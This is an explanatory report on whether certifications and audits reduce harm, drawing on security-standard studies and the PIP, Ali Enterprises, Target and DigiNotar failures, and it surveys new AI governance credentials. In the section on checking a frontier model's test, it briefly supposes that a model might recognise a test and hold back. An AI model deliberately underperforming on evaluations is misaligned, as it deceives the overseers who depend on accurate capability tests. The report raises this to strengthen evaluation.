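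Hospitals that used more security systems did not have fewer breaches, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*. Corey Angst, the lead author, said that only certain types of hospitals seemed to benefit from more systems, and that symbolic adopters were not among them. Even substantive adopters took time to see the benefits.

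Emily Block, who co-wrote the study, compared the symbolic adopters among the hospitals to people who buy a burglar alarm for the sticker and never turn it on. But she also said in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) that these hospitals had fewer breaches than those that took security more seriously, although serious adoption was beneficial in the long run.

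These findings are compatible if symbolic adopters had fewer breaches to begin with. They tended to be smaller and to belong to smaller health systems, so they may have been less attractive targets or less likely to notice an intrusion. A hospital that starts taking security seriously may also discover breaches it would previously have missed, so its number of recorded breaches could rise at first even if it had become safer.

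Angst and colleagues also had to infer which hospitals were symbolic adopters. Their statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups that differed in characteristics such as age and size. These characteristics are only indirect evidence of whether staff used the systems, since an old, small hospital can still have an excellent security team.

The hospital study examined security systems, not certificates, so it provides only indirect evidence about ISO/IEC 27001. It gives a reason to doubt that buying more security products or writing more policies is enough. Researchers could test the standard itself using the OHSAS study's method. They would get client names and certificate dates from certification bodies, then compare breaches at those companies with breaches at similar uncertified companies.

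The main difficulty, as with studies of certified managers, would be that breaches are rare. If 300 workplaces have five injuries each in a year, a 20% reduction means 1,200 injuries instead of 1,500, which is easy to detect. If 5% of 300 companies have a breach in a year, the same reduction means 12 breaches instead of 15, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Employers have to record injuries, but a company may never notice a breach or may have no duty to report it. Researchers would also need to know where in the company each breach happened, because a breach at an office the certificate doesn't cover is not evidence of whether the standard works.

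### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is narrower and more specific than ISO/IEC 27001. It covers five areas of technical control meant to stop common attacks from the internet. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about its own security and a certification body checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also examine a sample of its systems. Organisations must renew the certificate every year.

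In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said "we can now prove" the benefits of Cyber Essentials. According to the speech, organisations with the certification were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), by the security company CyberSmart, gives a different figure of 80% fewer claims, which it attributes to the 2023 annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on security.

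The certificate may not account for the whole difference in either figure. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible, so those that volunteer for a security check are probably more careful than most.

The official evaluation supports this suspicion. For Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, researchers surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. They found that:

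- Holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified.
- About 47% of holders had some other form of outside assurance for their security. Only 28% of the others used any security scheme, standard or set of principles.
- Holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the technical controls in place even without the certificate.

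The scheme may have caused some of the first two differences, since going through certification could make people more aware of the risks. But if holders are right about the third point, many would have had fewer claims anyway. Pye Tait Consulting notes that holders may be overconfident about what they would have done, and that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

The insurance data may add a further bias. CyberSmart says that certification often comes with free insurance. If the comparison included these policies, many of the certified organisations had never sought cover. Organisations that pay for cyber insurance separately may do so because they hold valuable data or have been attacked before, which would make them likely to claim more often. Some organisations with free cover may also forget that they have it, and so not claim.

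How much of the difference certification caused depends on how often its holders would have claimed without it:

reduction caused by certification = 1 − (observed ratio of claim rates ÷ ratio expected without certification)

A 92% difference means that holders claimed at 0.08 times the rate of other organisations. If holders would have claimed half as often as other organisations even without certification, then certification reduced their claims by 1 − (0.08 ÷ 0.5), or 84%. The table gives the results for both published figures.

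| How often holders would have claimed without certification | Reduction caused, if claims were 92% lower | Reduction caused, if claims were 80% lower |
|---|---|---|
| As often as other organisations | 92% | 80% |
| Half as often | 84% | 60% |
| A quarter as often | 68% | 20% |
| A fifth as often | 60% | None |

Selection alone could explain the 92% figure only if certificate holders would have claimed less than a tenth as often as others even without the scheme. That would be an extreme difference, so the controls seem likely to prevent some attacks, if the figure is right and the insurers compared similar policies. The 80% figure leaves much more room for doubt.

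There is also technical evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without them. The evaluation tested the controls themselves, but the basic certificate relies on the organisation's own account of whether it has them. A company that says it installs every update within two weeks, but has forgotten about an old server, could pass and still be easy to attack.

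Most of the evaluation's other results are opinions. For example, 82% of holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. People who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to favour it, and their confidence may be misplaced. According to the speech, organisations that required their suppliers to hold the certificate also had fewer incidents involving suppliers. Pye Tait Consulting asked organisations whether they had noticed such a reduction, which is weaker evidence than a count of incidents before and after.

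The government could settle much of this fairly cheaply by offering free certification and help with the controls to a random half of the small companies that applied, then comparing the two groups' insurance claims a year later. If 5% of companies normally made a claim and certification prevented 92% of those claims, the experiment would need only about 190 companies in each group, according to the formula in the previous section. With a normal claim rate of 1%, it would need about 1,000. The real numbers would be higher, since some companies would not finish the process, but still small compared with the 31,000 that already hold a certificate. Insurers could also compare the same customers' claims before and after certification, although a company that gets certified just after an attack would probably have made fewer claims the next year anyway.

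### Results by standard

The table includes the hospital study because it is about symbolic adoption, although it did not test a certificate.

| Standard or practice | Outcome measured | Design | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Survival, sales, jobs, pay and injuries | 471 adopters and 471 matched companies in California, with a larger sample for survival | Better survival and faster growth, with slightly fewer injuries | Nobody measured product quality, and adopters may have had better prospects |
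| OHSAS 18001 | Workplace injuries and illnesses | Changes at certified and matched US workplaces | 20% fewer cases after certification | Companies may have made other safety improvements at the same time |
| ISO 45001 | Injury rates and deaths | Comparison of 100 organisations | Lower rates among certified organisations | Safer organisations may be more likely to get certified |
| ISO 14001 | Environmental performance | Comparison of certified and uncertified sites | Better only where sites carried out the standard well | Careful sites may have better managers |
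| Hospital security systems | Data breaches | More than 5,000 US hospitals over nine years | More systems did not mean fewer breaches | The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters |
| Cyber Essentials | Insurance claims | Comparison of organisations with and without a certificate | 80% or 92% fewer claims | Careful organisations may be more likely to apply, and the insurance policies may differ |

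## Organisations that failed soon after passing an audit

Even if certification reduces injuries or security breaches on average, some certified organisations will still fail badly. In four well-documented cases, outside auditors or assessors had approved a breast implant maker, a clothing factory, a retailer and a company that vouched for the identity of websites before the problems came to light.

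### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants, which are in the EU's highest risk class for medical devices. It needed approval from a notified body to sell them. A notified body is a private organisation that a government has designated to check products against EU law. Manufacturers choose and pay their own notified body. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system.

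TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

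Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. This is plausible, as a hypothetical example shows. A manufacturer that sells 50,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs 15 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 5 tonnes of the approved kind, the other 10 tonnes must be something else. A manufacturer could forge invoices, but the auditor could check them with the supplier.

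A German appeal court rejected the claim. It held that TÜV Rheinland's work was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody had reason to suspect the manufacturer. The Court of Justice ruled instead that the work of notified bodies is meant to protect the people who use the devices. But it ruled that these bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, although the law allowed them to do all three. They had to take all necessary steps only when they had evidence that a device might not comply.

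The ruling left a gap, because an auditor who never reads the invoices is less likely to come across such evidence.

The Court of Justice left compensation to national law, and national courts disagreed. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had so far found it not liable. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's case later in 2017. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

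### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi that made jeans for export. Many were trapped behind locked exits, according to the press report *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (2012). Three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety.

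RINA, an Italian certification body, issued the certificate. RINA never visited the factory, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. It subcontracted the audits to a firm called RI&CA, which carried them out in June and July 2012. The standard's accreditation body, SAAS, had accredited RINA but not RI&CA. The campaign also says RI&CA had a controversial reputation because it approved an unusually high share of factories in Pakistan.

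RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit. It cites photographs taken after the fire and the company's actions before it as evidence that conditions changed substantially in the two months between the audit and the fire. This is possible, since someone can lock a door or remove a fire extinguisher in minutes.

A worker's account suggests a different explanation. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were installed only on the days auditors visited. If so, the factory may have met the standard only while the auditors were there. The auditors might have discovered this by interviewing workers away from the site or returning unannounced. Two months is also too short to explain faults in the building, such as too few staircases.

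The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, also relied on audits. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) states that an independent third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings were left, and that KiK had placed its orders in good faith. A buyer who believes that a factory is safe has little reason to pay for another staircase, but the owners still had legal duties and a building to lose. *Pakistan* (2020), an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, therefore goes too far in arguing that the certificate left neither KiK nor the owners with an incentive to improve safety.

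In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire and sentenced two men to death. The verdict does not explain why so many workers could not get out. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in compensation. A German court dismissed a further claim against the company in 2019 because the time limit had passed.

In September 2018, survivors' and labour organisations filed a complaint about RINA with the Italian government office that mediates disputes involving multinational companies. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its auditing, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

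### The theft of card data from Target

According to Digital Transactions, the American retailer Target told Congress that in September 2013 it had passed its annual assessment against the payment-card standard, PCI DSS. About two months later, attackers installed software on its tills that copied card data from memory before the system encrypted it. They stole the details of about 40 million cards. Target disclosed the theft on 19 December and later reported that the attackers had also taken contact details for up to 70 million people.

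In March 2014 two banks sued Target and the security company Trustwave for more than $5 million over a data breach at Target, according to American Banker's *Banks sue security vendor Trustwave after Target data breach*. Banks had to replace cards and reimburse customers after the breach. The plaintiffs alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems on 20 September 2013 and reported no vulnerabilities, and that it had monitored the network around the clock and still missed the breach.

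The case could have tested whether an assessor owes anything to the banks that rely on its work, but both banks withdrew within days of suing. Larose (2014), in *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave*, attributed the withdrawal to "an erroneous allegation against Trustwave". Trustwave denied having done any work for Target to reduce cyberthreats, according to Law360's *Trustmark National Bank et al v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc. et al* (2014), and Target had not told Congress who its assessor was. The lawsuit is therefore not evidence that Trustwave did anything wrong, and it produced no ruling on whether a careful assessor would have found the weaknesses.

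The banks also wrongly claimed that the standard required retailers to encrypt all the card data they handled. According to VentureBeat's *Lawsuit against Target and Trustwave gets the security standard all wrong*, it required this only for data that a company stored or sent over public networks. The rule didn't cover card data passing through a till's memory, so Target could have followed it perfectly and still lost the data. Visa had issued two warnings in 2013 about software that steals card data from memory.

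The card industry usually replies to such cases that an assessment shows compliance only when it takes place. Visa's chief risk officer went further in 2009, saying that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

Pointing out that time had passed is reasonable, because an assessor in September could not have found software that the attackers installed in November. Visa's claim is less informative than it sounds. PCI DSS contains hundreds of specific requirements. Suppose a company has to meet 200 of them and meets each one on 99% of days, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 200 on a given day is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Investigators who arrived after a breach would therefore find at least one unmet requirement about 87% of the time, whether or not it had let the attackers in, and they would find one just as often at companies that had not been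 breached.

Target bore much of the cost itself. In 2017 it paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia, and it reached separate settlements with banks and customers.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, the files a web browser uses to check that it has reached the real google.com. Anyone who could issue false certificates in DigiNotar's name could impersonate almost any website. The accounting firm PwC audited the company, and in November 2010 DigiNotar received a statement that it conformed to the Dutch scheme for certificate issuers. The statement was valid for three years.

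Attackers got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and issued their first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The investigators identified 531 false certificates and found that the attackers had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, which may have exposed users' emails and passwords.

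DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired investigators. It did not tell its auditor or the Dutch authorities. The public found out only after somebody posted the Google certificate online on 28 August.

DigiNotar's security faults were basic. One username and a weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates, and those servers had no antivirus software, according to *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012), a decision by the Dutch regulator OPTA. DutchNews.nl's *DigiNotar hack made possible as 30 software updates were ignored* (2012) reported that the company's website ran on software from March 2008 and that DigiNotar had ignored 30 updates. The website was therefore more than two years out of date when the auditors visited.

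*Rapport Evaluatie PKI*, Logica Business Consulting's evaluation for the Dutch government, explains how a company in this state could pass. The scheme called for an audit of the management system, which gave no direct assurance about the technical systems. The underlying standard described security in general terms and did not require regular penetration tests.

Auditors under the scheme sometimes went further, for example by checking firewall settings. But their reports listed only nonconformities, so readers of DigiNotar's reports could not tell whether the auditors had examined the measures that later failed.

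People who relied on the audit could easily have expected more from it. In a mailing-list exchange with Wilson (2011) of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, a participant quoted a statement about DigiNotar's controls. It gave "reasonable assurance" that the company protected its keys, the secret codes used to sign certificates, throughout their life cycles. The participant asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's audits.

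OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration in September 2011, and the company went bankrupt the same month. The bankruptcy trustee objected that the auditors had never criticised the way DigiNotar grouped its servers. OPTA replied that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not prove it is adequate, and that it would have found DigiNotar in breach of the rules even if nobody had broken in. The Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), a district court, upheld OPTA's decision.

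DigiNotar's former owners had sold it to the American security company VASCO in January 2011, with a guarantee that DigiNotar had taken all reasonable steps to secure its systems. An Amsterdam court also ordered them to repay the purchase price, which Computable put at €3.4 million and Advocatie at €3.7 million. None of these rulings was against the auditor, PwC. The Dutch accreditation body reviewed PwC's accreditation during the crisis and did not withdraw it.

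### What went wrong, and what a better auditor could have caught

Each failure had more than one possible cause:

| Case | Deception | Narrow scope | Passage of time | Weak inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Staff hid the industrial silicone | The law did not require auditors to test implants | Not a cause, since auditors kept returning | Every visit was announced, and nobody checked the invoices |
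| Ali Enterprises | A worker said extinguishers went up only for audits | Not a cause, since the standard covered safety | RINA's explanation for the conditions | RINA left the visits to a subcontractor |
| Target | None known | The encryption rule did not cover data in a till's memory | Attackers installed the software about two months later | Unknown, since no court examined the assessor's work |
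| DigiNotar | It concealed the break-in, but nothing shows that it misled the 2010 audit | The audit covered management, not technical systems | A minor factor, since the website software was already out of date | Unknown, since the audit report listed only faults |

A better-qualified auditor would probably have made the most difference at DigiNotar. A security specialist with ordinary scanning tools could have found the outdated website software quickly. Logica Business Consulting reports that NOREA, the Dutch association of IT auditors, does not let its members audit a management system without also assessing the technology behind it. The scheme did not require auditors to be NOREA members, and requiring this personal credential might have led to a deeper audit. The auditors would also have needed time. The scheme suggested how many days an audit should last, and some auditors took this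 as confirmation that they did not need to go into technical detail.

At Ali Enterprises, a fire-safety engineer could have spotted permanent faults in the building. But even the best-qualified auditor could not tell that a door was normally locked if managers unlocked it for the visit, so unannounced visits would have been more useful.

Expertise would have mattered least at PIP, because comparing invoices with sales takes more persistence than medical knowledge. TÜV Rheinland had no legal duty to make the comparison and, like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, risked upsetting a client by being thorough.

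Target is the hardest case to judge. The attackers got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and moved from there to the tills. A skilled tester might have found that route during the September assessment, but without the assessor's report, outsiders cannot tell whether the assessor missed it or Target opened it later.

### How often certified organisations fail

These four cases are well known because the organisations failed. They show that certified organisations can fail, but not how often they do, or whether they fail less often than uncertified ones.

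Suppose a country has 10,000 certified factories and 10,000 similar uncertified ones. In an average year, 5 of the certified factories and 20 of the uncertified ones have a deadly fire. Certified factories are then a quarter as likely to have a deadly fire, yet journalists could still report five disasters a year at factories that had passed an audit. If the numbers were reversed, there would be more such stories, but readers still could not work out the risk from them without knowing how many factories of each kind there were. Fires at certified factories may also get more attention because the certificate makes the story more shocking.

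Hindsight also makes auditors look worse, because after a fire it is clear which exits mattered. The auditors at Ali Enterprises had to cover nine subjects, including child labour and pay, and could check only a sample of the evidence on each.

Individual cases can still show details that are lost in averages. For example, comparing injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces could not have shown that a factory put up its fire extinguishers for the auditors.

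### Rules that changed afterwards

The EU adopted a new regulation on medical devices in April 2017, two months after the Schmitt ruling. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test a sample of its products or materials. One surprise visit in five years is not many, but a manufacturer can no longer be sure of having time to hide the evidence, as PIP did.

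RINA suspended its SA8000 audits in Pakistan within five days of the Karachi fire. It later reported that SAAS had significantly revised the standard, particularly on fire safety. Stricter requirements do little if a factory meets them only on audit days. Under the Pakistan Accord, an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions that began in 2023, engineers inspect the factories, the results are public, and the brands have a binding duty to support repairs.

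The 2016 edition of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, required anyone with administrator access to card systems to give a second proof of identity besides a password, even from inside the company's network. Previously, the rule applied only to people connecting from outside. The change makes stolen passwords less useful, but a company can still fall out of compliance the day after its assessment.

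The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that it would set further requirements for companies issuing digital certificates under the government's scheme, and that OPTA would discuss with PwC and KPMG how their audits could contribute more. In 2014, the EU replaced its rules on electronic signatures. Companies like DigiNotar must now report a serious breach within 24 hours, and those with "qualified" status must be audited at least every two years and send the report to the regulator. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* had doubted that an early draft of the EU rules would fix the system's failures, because the draft mainly extended an existing framework to more kinds of certificate.

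Browser makers found a remedy that relies less on auditors. Since 2018, Google Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public logs. A company can search these logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, so it may spot a forgery within days, even if the issuer has missed the break-in or kept it quiet.

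## The AI governance and AI audit credentials now on sale

DigiNotar's auditors could approve the company without expertise in its technology, and a rule requiring a technical credential might have led to a deeper audit. Employers and regulators have a similar reason to want credentials for people who manage, secure or audit AI systems. Most of the best-known AI credentials date from 2024 or later.

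The privacy association IAPP was early to enter this market, announcing the first exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential for April 2024 (IAPP, 2024). ISACA has since launched three credentials: Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) for auditors, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) for security managers and Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) for risk specialists. It plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026).

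TRECCERT, another certification body, certifies people to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISC2 is developing a credential in AI security. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) quotes ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, as saying in October that the credential "doesn't even have a name yet".

| Credential | Issuer | Available | Who it is for | Exam |
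|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | IAPP | Since April 2024 | Anyone | 100 questions, 15 of them unscored |
| AAIA | ISACA | Since May 2025 | Holders of the CISA or certain other audit and accounting qualifications | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours |
| AAISM | ISACA | Since August 2025 | Holders of the CISM or CISSP | 90 questions |
| AAIR | ISACA | Since April 2026 | People with IT risk experience and one of 25 listed credentials | 90 questions |
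| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | TRECCERT | Now | Auditors of AI management systems | Online, with remote supervision |
| AI security credential | ISC2 | Expected in early 2027 | People with four years' relevant experience, or holders of certain ISC2 credentials | Trial planned for December 2026 |

Other security certifiers have entered the market. CompTIA launched its SecAI+ exam in February 2026, according to *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026). Korinchak also lists three AI exams from GIAC, the certifying affiliate of the training company SANS.

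The AAIA exam costs $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others, according to ISACA's 2025 candidate guide, and candidates who pass pay another $50 to apply for the certificate. The AIGP exam cost $649 for IAPP members and $799 for others at its launch. Non-members also pay the IAPP $250 every two years to keep the credential, so a non-member who passed first time at the launch price would spend $1,049 on the exam and the first two years. TRECCERT's standard price is €699.

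Holders of the AIGP and AAIA renew by recording continuing education and do not have to retake the exam. The AAIA must be renewed every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US government database of occupations. The AIGP lasts two years. The IAPP's study guide gives the AIGP requirement as 20 credits a year, but Training Camp's *IAPP AIGP Certification*, an article from a company that sells exam courses, gives it as 20 every two years.

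It is unclear how many people hold any of these credentials, because the issuers' launch announcements and exam guides do not give a number. In March 2024, the IAPP's president, J. Trevor Hughes, said that more than 4,000 people had signed up for AIGP training, but some of them may never have taken the exam.

### Open entry or an addition to an older credential

Anyone can take the AIGP exam. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study, so a lawyer or product manager could prepare in a month of evenings. An employer can therefore treat a pass as some evidence of knowledge, but not as evidence that the holder has done AI governance work.

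The AIGP takes a lot from the IAPP's privacy credentials. Like the CIPP, it helps people make sense of complicated new laws, and its study guide still calls renewal credits "continuing privacy education". This background is useful for AI governance because many AI systems process personal data and privacy officers already know how to assess a project's risks before it starts, though it helps less with finding out whether a model works.

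ISACA instead builds on credentials that people already have. According to ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA*, the AAIA is for auditors who already have a strong understanding of the audit process. The exam can therefore concentrate on AI. When the CISA and CRISC were new, ISACA awarded them to experienced people without an exam, but everyone has to pass an exam to earn the AAIA.

An add-on credential is only as informative as the credential it requires. CISA holders can take the AAIA whatever their current job. ISACA also accepts internal auditors and several kinds of accountant, but only if their role focuses on IT audit or advice. The AAIR accepts a wider range of credentials. ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* lists 25, including the CISSP and the CISA. Two AAIR holders may therefore have little in common besides some experience of IT risk and the same 90-question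 exam.

ISC2's planned credential combines the two approaches. Candidates without an ISC2 credential will need four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's subject areas. A current CISSP will satisfy the whole experience requirement, so a CISSP holder who has never secured an AI system could earn the new credential by passing the exam. ISC2 is also adding AI questions to all its existing exams, which will make it harder to say what the separate credential adds.

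For now, these credentials are mostly voluntary. According to Training Camp's *What Is AIGP?*, neither the AIGP nor ISACA's AI credentials are on the US Defense Department's list of qualifications for security jobs, which greatly increased demand for the CISSP.

### What the AIGP exam covers

The current AIGP body of knowledge took effect on 2 February 2026. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides it into four domains, with 13 areas in total:

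1. **Foundations of AI governance** has three areas. They cover what AI is, why it needs governance, and how an organisation sets expectations and policies for it.
2. **Laws, standards and frameworks** has four areas, all about rules. They include privacy law, other existing laws, laws written for AI and industry standards.
3. **Governing AI development** has three areas, which cover designing a system, managing the data used to train and test it, and releasing and maintaining it.
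4. **Governing AI deployment and use** has three areas, which cover deciding whether to use a system, assessing it and overseeing its use.

Only two of the 13 areas mention testing or assessing a system, and one of those is about managing the test data. Most of the exam appears to be about law and process, though this is a rough estimate because the areas may not get equal numbers of questions.

Even the more technical questions can be fairly general. In one sample question, candidates choose which three of five metrics to track once a model is in use. The options include data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. A candidate can recognise that drift matters without knowing how to measure it.

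The 2026 revision mainly added law. The part on AI legislation now covers laws other than the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* lists only two other changes, which are more examples and the addition of the word "system" in various places. Typically, 10–15% of each version of the exam changes in a year, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. That is probably enough to keep up with legislation, but an exam on testing models would need to change faster.

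### What the AAIA exam covers

The AAIA has three domains. The number of questions in each is approximate, and a few of the 90 are trial questions that do not count:

| Domain | Share | Questions | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | 30 | Policies, risk management, privacy, ethics and regulation |
| AI operations | 46% | 41 | Data, development, changes, supervision, testing, threats and incidents |
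| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | 19 | Planning, sampling, evidence, data analysis and reports |

This is more technical than the AIGP, but model testing is still a small part of it. Testing techniques are one of seven topics in the operations domain, and would account for about six questions if the topics had equal weight. Testing has a similar share of the AAIR. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* lists the training, testing and validation of models as one of four topics in a domain worth 21%, or about five questions on the same assumption.

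ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the AAIA supports. Twelve involve evaluating an organisation's policies, programmes, metrics or division of responsibilities, such as its privacy programme or supplier management. The task that names algorithms and models is to evaluate whether they match the organisation's objectives, policies and procedures, which is the kind of checking that Power criticised.

ISACA states in a brochure that passing the exam "demonstrates the ability to audit AI-driven systems, including large language models", but candidates only answer multiple-choice questions and do not audit anything. Their result depends on the total they get right, regardless of domain, so someone could get every question on testing techniques wrong and still pass.

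The two credentials can still be useful for ordinary AI audits. Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The worst problems may be that nobody approved the purchase, nobody checks whom the software rejects, and nobody knows which laws apply. A holder of the AIGP or AAIA should know to ask about all three.

### Checking a test of a frontier model

The gap is much wider for frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network. The model fails in all 50 attempts, and the developer reports that it is not dangerous in this respect.

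An auditor trained in process could confirm that the developer had a testing policy, that staff ran the test before release and that a senior manager signed the report. The report's conclusion could still be wrong. If the model's true success rate were 5.8%, it would fail 50 attempts in a row about one time in 20. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

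Someone checking the evaluation would also need to ask:

- Did the testers give the model the tools and time that a real attacker would have?
- Did the model fail because the task was too hard, or because the test software was broken?
- Did the model recognise the test and hold back?

To find out, the checker has to read logs, run code and perhaps repeat part of the test, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution measurements. That takes programming, statistics and practical experience with models. The AAIA's material on sampling and evidence might prompt a holder to ask for the logs and the number of attempts, but the exam does not show whether the holder could interpret them.

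An ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor checks a company's procedures. The auditor might confirm that an AI developer tests its models before release, but the credential does not certify that they can judge whether those tests are any good.

ISC2's exam may come closer to this kind of work, since one of its six domains covers AI threats, testing and the management of systems over their lifetime, and another covers secure architecture and engineering. But the exam is about security, and a secure model can still give biased or dangerous answers.

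### Who has checked the issuers

In September 2025, the UK government found it difficult to judge the quality of existing AI assurance certifications. It added that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

ANAB, the American body that accredits the CISSP, has since accredited TRECCERT's ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certification under ISO/IEC 17024. TRECCERT describes this as a world first for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation does not contradict the UK government's finding about UKAS, but ANAB belongs to the international recognition arrangement, so British employers have at least one accredited option.

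It is less clear whether the larger issuers' credentials are accredited. ISACA's 2025 guide names the CISA, CRISC, CISM and CGEIT as accredited, but not the AAIA. O*NET OnLine lists both the AAIA and the AAISM as accredited by ANSI, ANAB's parent organisation. ISACA may have gained accreditation after it published the guide, or the database may be wrong. Employers who care about accreditation can ask ANAB.

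Training Camp says the AIGP is not accredited because the programme is new. That is plausible, since a new exam may not yet have the test data needed for accreditation. In its profile on a credential website, the IAPP says its Canadian and Asian privacy credentials lack this data because they are too small.

Accreditation would also only partly address the UK government's concern about quality, because ISO/IEC 17024 does not require evidence that people who pass go on to do better work.

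### Whether holders do better work

The announcements that launched the AIGP and AAIR cite no study comparing holders' work with anyone else's. There has been little time for such a study, since the AIGP is less than three years old and the AAIR less than one.

Before launching its AI security exam, ISC2 is collecting more evidence than a new credential needs to attract buyers. About 10,000 professionals contributed to its job task analysis, and it sought 3,000 volunteers for the trial exam. Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, said the trial would help show whether the exam measures competence in AI security "reliably, fairly and defensibly".

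But the trial cannot show whether high scorers are better at securing AI systems unless ISC2 also looks at their work.

The trial would be a good opportunity to do that, because the volunteers will presumably include people who would fail. ISC2 could later test some of them on finding known weaknesses in a test system and compare the results with their exam scores. With about 780 people, roughly a quarter of the planned volunteers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1. The volunteers may be keener than most candidates, but the result would still be better evidence than a survey of satisfied credential holders.

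### The case for selling credentials now

The issuers argue that organisations cannot wait for a settled profession. Hughes spoke in 2024 of "an urgent need to scale and professionalize the workforce". ISACA's *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025) reported on a survey of 3,029 professionals in fields such as security and audit. Nearly a third of organisations expected to add AI-related jobs over the following year. Maundrill reports that 32% of respondents said their employer provided no AI training.

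ISACA sells AI training, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of it. The shortage may still be real, and a short exam is one of the fastest ways to get people to learn the basics. But a survey showing too little training only supports more training, which companies could provide without buying credentials.

The argument for a shared vocabulary is better. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, written for the IAPP, says that product, legal, engineering and policy teams all play a part in AI governance, and that unclear responsibilities can lead them to duplicate each other's work. If a lawyer thinks an "impact assessment" covers harm to the public and an engineer thinks it covers server capacity, each may assume the other has dealt with the risk. An exam based on a published list of terms can help prevent this, and for that purpose it only has to show that people know the terms.

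An early vocabulary can also become outdated. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* that ISACA has responded to AI by updating its certifications and training more quickly. That should keep the exams closer to the work, but it means two people with the same credential may have studied different things.

### Which AI jobs are ready for certification

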